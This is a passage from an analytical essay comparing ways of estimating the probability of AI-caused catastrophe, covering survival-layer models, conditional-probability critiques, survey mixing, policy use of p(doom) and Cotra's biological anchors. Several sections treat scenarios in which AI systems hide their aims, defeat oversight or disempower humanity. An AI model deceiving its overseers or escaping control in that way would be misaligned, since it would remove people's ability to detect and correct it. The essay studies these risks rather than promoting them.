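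Another objection is that an AI system can do well on some of the questions by copying the current prediction market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites an older model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the market prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the test in August and found none that had clearly beaten the market price they were given. Since the superforecasters' median had not clearly beaten it either, this shows a weakness in the test more than in the AI systems.

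In the best comparison so far, ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same questions at the same time in the summer of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier they had won by 20. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. Hatch does not regard Metaculus professionals as superforecasters in his company's sense, but on short-term questions AI systems are clearly near the top human level.

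This success has changed some minds about intuition. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks machines lack the feel people get from experience for how things tend to go. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he considers this intuition less important than he had believed, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. A machine can do the research and look up a historical rate for almost every part of a question. That is a good reason to doubt experts who say their skill cannot be written down, at least where historical rates exist. There are none for AI catastrophe, and good short-term forecasts by machines are no better a guide to it than good short-term forecasts by superforecasters.

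Being able to rerun an AI forecaster also doesn't make its forecast an explicit model. Alexander asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, citing a "conjunctive chain of requirements" that included the biology of the viruses, the project's timetable and people's willingness to use nasal sprays every day. The answer may well be sensible, since another system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, but the explanation included no probability for any of the requirements. A reader who knows of a promising new vaccine can run the system again and get a new number, but can't work out from the explanation what the 7% should become.

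## Estimates built from the ways humanity could survive

Carlsmith and the superforecasters multiplied the probabilities of six things that would all have to go wrong. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead listed the things that could save humanity and multiplied the chances that each one fails. They hoped to shift the burden of proof, because anyone who expects humanity to survive also relies on a story, which may be just as speculative as the stories of destruction that people tend to dismiss.

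### Four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if, within the next few thousand years, AI causes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to run their own lives. They list four ways to avoid this:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough (technical plateau).
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough (cultural plateau).
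3. Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment).
4. Some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

They doubt a technical plateau because of the money and talent going into AI, and because AI systems could help build better ones. Millions of systems with only human-level abilities might also be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and weaponry. Some critics argue that current methods can't produce real planning, or will run out of human data to learn from. Even if the critics are right, these limits might delay powerful AI only by decades, and the forecast covers millennia.

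A ban would have to last just as long. Governments don't agree that AI is an existential threat, developers gain the rewards while everyone shares the risk, and a country that stops developing AI gives its rivals an advantage. An accident might change this. One that killed half of humanity would surely persuade the survivors, but the small accidents that are much more likely would not be persuasive. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, yet cars remain legal even though they kill over a million people a year. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a safety technique that prevents a small disaster could also prevent the ban that would have stopped a much larger one. They don't recommend causing accidents, but they do recommend preparing to make political use of any that happen.

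An AI system can be aligned without being good. A system whose only goal is to do abstract mathematics might leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that help them beat competitors, and most goals require energy and computing power that humans also want. If a powerful system flew off into space, its makers would go back to work on one they could use.

Oversight always depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 95% over 3,000 years. But the argument holds only if the risk persists. If it started at 1% a year and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never reach 10%. Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous periods to keep recurring, because new abilities will sometimes outpace safety methods and developers will use any safety margin to build something more powerful. That is plausible, but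 the estimate for oversight then depends on a guess about the very distant future.

### From 0.01% to 66%

To calculate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare it to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives if any of them lands heads. They try out the opinions of five imaginary people:

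| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as a gap in the chance of survival, but the two chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three.

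Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two kinds of plateau together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They consider this a strong claim, but it is not obviously unreasonable, and some people who take the danger seriously are more confident than that.

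### Five ways out and a total of 2.6%

One of them is the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everybody. He thought they were far too certain, and gave five ways out. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply in 2026 and restated the five in a form that the blogger accepted:

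| Way out | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods, and developers use them | 70% | 30% |
| People catch dangerous systems, shut them down and ban them until alignment is solved | 60% | 40% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

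The chance that all five fail is:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%

This is the same calculation as in *AI Survival Stories*, with different inputs and one more layer. The numbers are closer than the conclusions sound. Cappelen and colleagues present 5% as a threat that is hard to ignore, while the blogger calls himself a "rosy optimist" at 2.6%. But he thinks people are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and wants the world to do far more about the risk.

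The blogger denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, writing, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He contrasted his list with Silver's six stages, where Trump was very likely to pass the rest once he had passed the first few. In the blogger's view, catastrophe would still be far from certain after several safeguards had failed.

### Harms's reply

Harms answers that calling a number conditional does not make it conditional. The blogger had also defended his total by saying that many of the steps were uncertain on an "outside view" of each one. Harms responds with an example in which humanity, to survive the next hundred years of superintelligence, has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone with no particular knowledge of 2093 might think 99% a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving that year. But 0.99^100 is 37%, so the same guess for every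 year gives a 63% chance of doom. A guess that sounds cautious for one step can produce an extreme total, and whether the total is high or low depends on what the steps are.

Harms also accuses the blogger of counting the same evidence twice. The blogger expects researchers to find better alignment methods partly because they can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But by that stage the calculation already assumes that ordinary training, which includes reinforcement learning, has failed. Harms would merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The merger leaves the total at 2.6%, but it shows that two moderate-looking estimates of 70% imply much higher confidence when combined. If the blogger would answer only 70% when asked directly whether any alignment method will work in time, his total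 should be 8.6%.

Harms treats the 60% for a shutdown similarly. A shutdown requires an AI to do something frightening, and people to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms points out that five conditions with an 80% chance each have only a one in three chance of all holding. Replacing 60% with 33% raises the total to 4.3%. But this argument multiplies moderate probabilities into a low one, which is the pattern Harms objects to. The five conditions are also not independent, because a disaster big enough to unite governments would make a ban easier to get.

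The blogger's list also covers only misaligned AI. Harms adds deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, a gradual loss of human influence through competition, and dangers nobody has thought of. The blogger separately put the risk from other uses of AI at about 8%. If the two kinds of catastrophe can't both happen, the blogger's total is about 10.6%, roughly four times the usually quoted 2.6%.

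In the comments on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, one reader objected that Harms had taken the blogger too literally. The blogger had credited "RLHF", training on human ratings of a model's answers, with making AI safe, but the reader thought he meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that this was possible and added a note to the essay, although another commenter thought the blogger had not always used the term so broadly. The broad reading makes the first 70% easier to defend but makes the second 70% harder to defend, because it leaves researchers fewer methods to try after the ordinary ones fail.

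Another commenter, who had recently debated the blogger, had warned him about the multiple-stage fallacy but could not say what was wrong with his stages.

### Three safeguards with a common weakness

This example shows how much a shared cause could change the 2.6%. Suppose the blogger's last three numbers are his estimates for each safeguard on its own, given that ordinary training has failed. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that AI systems will be very good at hiding their aims. If they are, alignment methods will often only seem to work, people will rarely catch a dangerous system, and humanity will start to resist too late. The numbers below are invented, but they average out to the blogger's.

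| Safeguard | Fails if AI hides its aims well (25%) | Fails if it does not (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment methods | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Shutdown and ban | 85% | 25% | 40% |
| AI too weak to win | 95% | 75% | 80% |

The new total takes four steps:

1. If AI hides its aims well, all three fail with probability 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.727.
2. If it does not, they all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.019.
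3. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.727 + 0.75 × 0.019 = 0.196. Multiplying the three averages in the table gives only 0.096.
4. Including the first two safeguards, the total is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.196 = 0.053, or 5.3%.

The estimate doubles, mostly because a shutdown becomes less likely. Once the better alignment methods have failed, the chance that AI is hiding its aims well rises from 25% to 75%, and the chance that people catch it and ban it falls from 60% to 30%. If the blogger was already assuming that every alignment method had failed when he chose 60%, his 2.6% stands, but only he can say whether he was.

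Even if the three safeguards share a cause of failure, they can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, which is 30% of the time. This criticism can therefore raise the total to at most 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 8.1%. To get close to the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares, Harms also needs to dispute the individual numbers.

The same weakness affects *AI Survival Stories*. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to their four stories as structurally independent, but later admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since an AI in conflict with humanity is also harder to control. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no reason to prefer one answer to another, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than the model at first suggests. A simple calculation supports this. If four independent layers each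 fail half the time, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. If they instead share a single unknown failure rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, that chance averages 20%.

### Ways to survive that nobody listed

Leaving a safeguard off the list raises the estimated probability of catastrophe. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world with many superhuman systems, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humans survive in this world without overseeing anything. Since a forecaster will probably miss some ways humanity could survive, Dung regards the result of a survival list as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. A list of the steps or routes to disaster gives a lower bound for the same reason. Dung recommends making both estimates. If the lower bound is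 higher than the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

Adding an entry for "any other way to survive" makes a list logically complete, but Dung doubts this helps, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and would add a world of competing AI systems as a fifth story. If it had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. They doubt they have missed much else. Someone estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons to stay away, and the real reason will rarely be anything else. But people can list those reasons because they have seen many guests miss parties, and there is less reason to trust the list of survival stories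 when nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

The term "upper bound" can also mislead. The total is an upper bound only if the conditional probabilities are right, and the example of AI that hides its aims shows how errors in them can make the total too low. The blogger's 2.6%, which has no deadline, is lower than the 5% that Carlsmith called a lower bound for catastrophe by 2070. The two may just disagree, but a single forecaster who gave both estimates would fail Dung's test.

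### Adding up the routes to disaster

Forecasters who list routes to disaster can commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If ten separate routes each have a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who finds 1% suspiciously precise and writes 3% for each will get a total of 30% instead of 10%. Support theory predicts that just naming the routes will raise the estimate in a similar way.

People seldom write such sums down. More often, someone says that AI could go wrong in many ways, which may be true, and leaves the listener to imagine the total. An imagined total is harder to check than a written one. Harms's list of omitted routes could also lead a reader to imagine a total, although Harms gives no numbers for them.

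*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), combines multiplication and addition. In their model, transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, and its goals are misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If they are aligned at first, they may go wrong later, for example because the AI's actions have side effects that nobody foresaw. With probability p₄ the AI is not corrigible, meaning that its goals can't be corrected when this happens. The total adds the two routes:

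p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner chose values that roughly reproduce well-known public estimates:

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% |
| Chances Are Slim | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
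| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The paper states that the components are its own illustrations, not the opinions of Yudkowsky, Hinton, Amodei or anyone else whose total they match. Four adjustable numbers can reproduce any total, so the table is not evidence about the size of the risk. Similar totals can also reflect different worries, as with the two reviewers who gave Carlsmith's conclusion 2%. The "Radically Agnostic" forecaster thinks transformative AI may never come, while the "Machines of Loving Grace" forecaster is sure that it will and expects people to stay in charge.

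In "Aligned ASI Possible", AI that is misaligned from the start contributes 25 percentage points to the total, and AI that goes wrong later contributes 23. A forecaster who forgot the second route but gave the same answers to the other three questions would get about half the total.

### Answering 50% to everything

Because people tend towards moderate numbers, the choice of list affects the total. The extreme case is someone who answers 50% to every question:

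| What the list contains | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps to catastrophe, all required (Carlsmith) | 0.5^6 | 1.6% |
| Five safeguards, any one sufficient (Bentham's Bulldog) | 0.5^5 | 3.1% |
| Four safeguards, any one sufficient (Cappelen and colleagues) | 0.5^4 | 6.25% |
| Two routes that share their first two steps (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 | 18.75% |
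| Four things that must all go right for humanity to survive | 1 − 0.5^4 | 93.75% |

The last row is closest to how Soares and Lifland see the problem. The three rows above it show that framing a forecast around survival does not by itself make it more pessimistic. Cappelen and colleagues wanted to challenge optimists, but each safeguard added to their list lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe, just as each extra premise lowers Carlsmith's estimate.

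The blogger's published estimate of 2.6% is very close to the 3.1% he would have reached by answering 50% to all five questions. His individual answers are far from 50%, so he was not merely guessing, but they balance out. Most of the gap between his total and 50% comes from his listing five ways humanity could survive.

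## Uncertain premises and false precision

Carlsmith, the superforecasters and Bentham's Bulldog gave a single number for each premise, although few of them would insist on 40% rather than 30% or 50%. Carlsmith also gave a range for the overall probability, from about 1% to about 40%, but did not estimate how likely each value in it was. The health economist Alex Bates tried to do so in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) by replacing each single number with a probability distribution. He concluded that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the risk.

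### Mixing 42 people's answers

Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the FTX Future Fund, which put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives. He surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three sites where AI risk is a common concern. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions took the arrival of AGI for granted and adapted Carlsmith's premises:

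| Condition, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
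| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The averages multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked about the whole question directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six conditions and multiply the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. One run might combine an optimist's number for alignment with a pessimist's number for disempowerment and four other people's numbers for the rest. The technique comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to argue that nobody should be surprised to see no sign of alien civilisations.

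About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarised them as a risk of 1.6%, but his main claim is that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3%. Low products are common because a high answer cannot make up for a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise the product.

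### 6,400 planets

As a simpler case, suppose 6,400 planets are about to develop AI, and catastrophe requires six premises to be true. On each planet, each premise has a probability of either 10% or 90%. Both values are equally common, and each premise's probability is independent of the others.

| Premises at 90% | Number of planets | Risk on each | Planets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 53% | 53.1 |
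| 5 | 600 | 5.9% | 35.4 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 0.66% | 9.8 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.07% | 1.5 |
| 2 or fewer | 2,200 | under 0.01% | 0.1 |

About 100 planets are lost, so the mean risk is 1.6%. The median risk is only 0.07%, and 89% of planets have a risk below 3%.

People who do not know which kind of planet they live on should still put their risk at 1.6%. Suppose the people on each planet can buy perfect protection for 1% of everything they have. If they all buy it, they give up the equivalent of 64 planets and save 100. If they all go by the median, they refuse, and lose 100 planets to save the equivalent of 64. A low median means that most of the danger is concentrated in a few bad combinations, but it does not reduce the risk for someone who has to decide without knowing which combination applies.

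Now suppose that the six premises are always all high or all low. Each premise still averages 50%, but 3,200 planets have a 53% risk and the others have a risk of one in a million. About 1,700 planets are lost, and the mean risk is 27%. If exactly three premises were high on every planet, the mean would be 0.07%. The same six averages can therefore give a mean risk of 0.07%, 1.6% or 27%, and the 1.6% figure comes from assuming that the premises are independent.

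A forecaster could also reach 27% with single numbers, by conditioning properly, as with the candidate who might be strong or weak.

### What happened to the 18.7%

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, so it matches the mean in the planet example only by coincidence. He converted each product into odds, averaged the odds by multiplying them and taking a root, and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%.

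A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, pointed out that finding the ordinary mean did not require a simulation, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the answers vary independently. Bates checked this and got 9.74%, with the small difference probably due to missing answers. Uncertainty by itself therefore had not lowered the estimate. The estimate fell from 18.7% to 9.7% because the averages in his table were geometric means of odds, and from 9.7% to 1.6% because he summarised the products in the same way.

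Bates used the geometric mean of odds because an ordinary mean hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. Some of his critics agreed that it is a sensible default for pooling different people's forecasts. But he also described the products as possible worlds, and the overall risk across possible worlds is the ordinary mean. In his results, 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so it cannot be 1.6%.

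An employee of the FTX Foundation made the same point with a bet that wins $80 or loses $20. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the arithmetic mean is 25%, and the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would lead people to turn the bet down. Bates answered that he saw no principled reason to prefer either mean here, and that any single figure leaves out the distribution.

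The survey data provide a test of the independence assumption. Multiplying each of the 42 respondents' own answers together gives a mean of about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when answers are mixed across respondents. Carlsmith's reviewers showed a similar gap. Bates called correlation the strongest argument against his method, but thought that an error of about half would not ruin an estimate whose order of magnitude was already uncertain. That is fair for a rough estimate, but the error matters more for the argument that the contest's 15% was much too high, since 17.3% is slightly above it.

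Another commenter imagined Aida, who gives all six premises 10%, and Bjorn, who gives them all 99%. Multiplying the six premises gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, and the ordinary mean of those two results is 47%. Mixing their answers premise by premise lowers the mean to 2.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds for the two original results gives 0.4%. Bates preferred 0.4%, because 47% barely reflects how confident Aida is.

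Whether to mix the experts' answers depends on why each expert's answers are correlated. Mixing dilutes a bias if Bjorn is simply gloomy, but it loses the connections between his answers if they come from a theory of AI that bears on all six premises. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected AI systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that someone could always switch them off. The first belief supports the second, because a system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. The estimate should therefore keep at least some of the correlation.

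Another problem with Bates's claim about low-risk worlds is that he measured disagreement between people. Someone who gives a premise 50% may think of it as a coin toss, or may think its probability is either 1% or 99% and not know which. The survey records the same answer for both. Half of the products were below 3%, which reflects how much 42 people disagreed but is hardly any evidence of how risk varies across possible worlds. A few people also had a large influence on the result. When Bates removed the most extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, his headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and he acknowledged that he had overlooked this limitation.

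Distributions are still useful for deciding what to investigate. Bates compares the problem to buying a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. If the risk is really 50% for houses wired by one particular electrician and 1% for all others, the buyer should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. In his survey, the condition that best separated high totals from low ones was whether people could contain a misaligned AI. He therefore recommended more research on containment, which is sound advice even if the 1.6% estimate is wrong.

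### Should governments use these numbers?

The same 42 questionnaires have produced estimates of 1.6%, 7%, 9.7%, 17.3%, 18.7% and 23.2%. Reporting any of them to a decimal place is false precision, like the error bounds in WASH-1400 that the Lewis committee found far too narrow.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or a personal track record, but that none of these is available for AI catastrophe.

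Insurers can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent AI to estimate that risk the same way. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk that applied only to current technology. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to relate them to large ones. Nobody has comparable laws for technological progress or how governments will react to it.

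To argue that track records do not help, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. Telling them apart by their Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts. The example is right about tiny probabilities, but much of the dispute over AI is between numbers like 1% and 20%. Fifty questions would usually expose a forecaster who gave 20% to events that happen 1% of the time, because ten events would be expected and one or none would usually occur. The harder problem, as with the superforecasters, is that those questions would be about subjects other than AI catastrophe.

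Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They don't think a forecaster's hunch qualifies, especially when the policy burdens some groups, as a ban on openly released AI models would. They also think probability estimates are a poor way to communicate risk. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to use forecasts for measurable things such as AI's effects on jobs.

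Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it does not follow from the unreliability of forecasts.

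*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers cannot avoid using rough, contested probabilities from experts when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the rule would cut the risk by a tenth, because p(doom) doesn't measure how much a given rule would change the risk, or even in which direction.

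Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, argues that numbers let us track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios and descriptions. This is a good argument for forecasts that will resolve, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support such forecasts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position in between, arguing that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

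### The cost of rounding

Using words instead of numbers to avoid false precision can obscure the estimate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

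To measure what such vagueness costs, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people from the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, for example, everything under 50% becomes 25%. The table gives the average increase in error over 380 questions:

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
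|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal categories, as in US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three categories ("low", "medium", "high") | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories ("likely", "unlikely") | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. A 2% forecast for an event that does not happen has a squared error of 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises the error to 0.0625. The median losses were much lower, at 10.2% with seven equal categories and 141.7% with two.

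For most people, seven categories preserved nearly all the useful information, and only the best forecasters gained much from finer distinctions. The lowest category, from 0 to 14%, matters most for AI catastrophe. In that range, rounding improved ordinary forecasters' median accuracy by 0.5% but increased the superforecasters' median error by 32.2%.

Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before each question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts over several years. They could show that the difference between 2% and 7% was informative only because they knew the outcomes of all 380 questions. Nobody can run this test on AI catastrophe, so we do not know whether a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is more informative than "very unlikely".

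The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% fall into the same category on either seven-part scale, so a minister who heard "remote" from both groups would not learn how far apart their estimates were. It seems best to give a number, rounded to one digit, and say how much it changes under other reasonable assumptions.

### When the calculation may be wrong

However carefully someone rounds a result, the reasoning behind it can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability, because it assumes that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

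P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from that possibility.

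A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven that put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. It did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw was harmless.

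For AI, the formula matters most for extreme estimates. Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is 5%, the total is 0.05%, or 2,500 times higher. The formula also lowers very high estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk at 99%. If there is a 10% chance that his argument fails, and the risk in that case is 20%, the total falls to 91%, and the chance of survival rises from 1% to 9%.

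The correction can raise or lower estimates in between. Suppose Carlsmith's original 5% has a 30% chance of resting on a flawed argument. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the total falls to 3.8%, and if it would be 20%, the total rises to 9.5%. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, no model can supply the chance of a flaw or the risk if there is one, so somebody has to estimate both directly.

Ord and colleagues recommend reducing the chance of a flaw by adding independent arguments. Physicists used three such arguments about black holes in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would quickly decay, and that stable ones would keep an electric charge and so would already have been detected through their destruction of stars. They also argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers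 can still see. A mistake in one argument would not invalidate the others. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers, Good Judgment's superforecasters and Bates's respondents are not independent checks of this kind, because all three groups worked from versions of the same six premises.

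## Cotra's biological anchors after six years

Nobody can yet check most of the probabilities people have assigned to Carlsmith's six premises. Feasibility is a partial exception, because when powerful AI becomes possible depends on things people measure, such as how much computation AI developers buy and what it costs. Cotra's 2020 report used such measurements to forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

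An estimate of the risk of catastrophe by a given year can depend heavily on when transformative AI is expected to arrive. Suppose someone thinks the technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. Cotra's model gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so the risk by 2031 is about 1%. If the chance of arrival by then were 50%, the risk would be 5% under the same assumption.

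### Six comparisons with biology

The model's unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them. Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. *Biological Anchors* explains the main one:

1. The brain has about 10^15 synapses. Each fires about once a second and does roughly one FLOP of work each time, so the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. (Carlsmith, in an earlier report, had put the figure between 10^13 and 10^17.)
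2. Engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so an equally capable AI system might need ten times as much, or 10^16.
3. A neural network doing that much work would have about 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 had about 10^11.
4. Experience with smaller networks suggests that training this one would take about 10^30 FLOP, multiplied by the system's "horizon" in seconds.

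The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra used three ranges, according to a summary of the model by the research group Epoch AI: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The midpoint of the second range on a logarithmic scale is about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, which makes the training requirement 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

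Three other comparisons skip some of these steps. The first is with a human brain, which performs 10^24 FLOP while growing up if it does 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds. Cotra considered this far too low because it is only ten times what GPT-3 took, and she settled on 10^28 FLOP. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, treating them all as tiny worms. The last comparison assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

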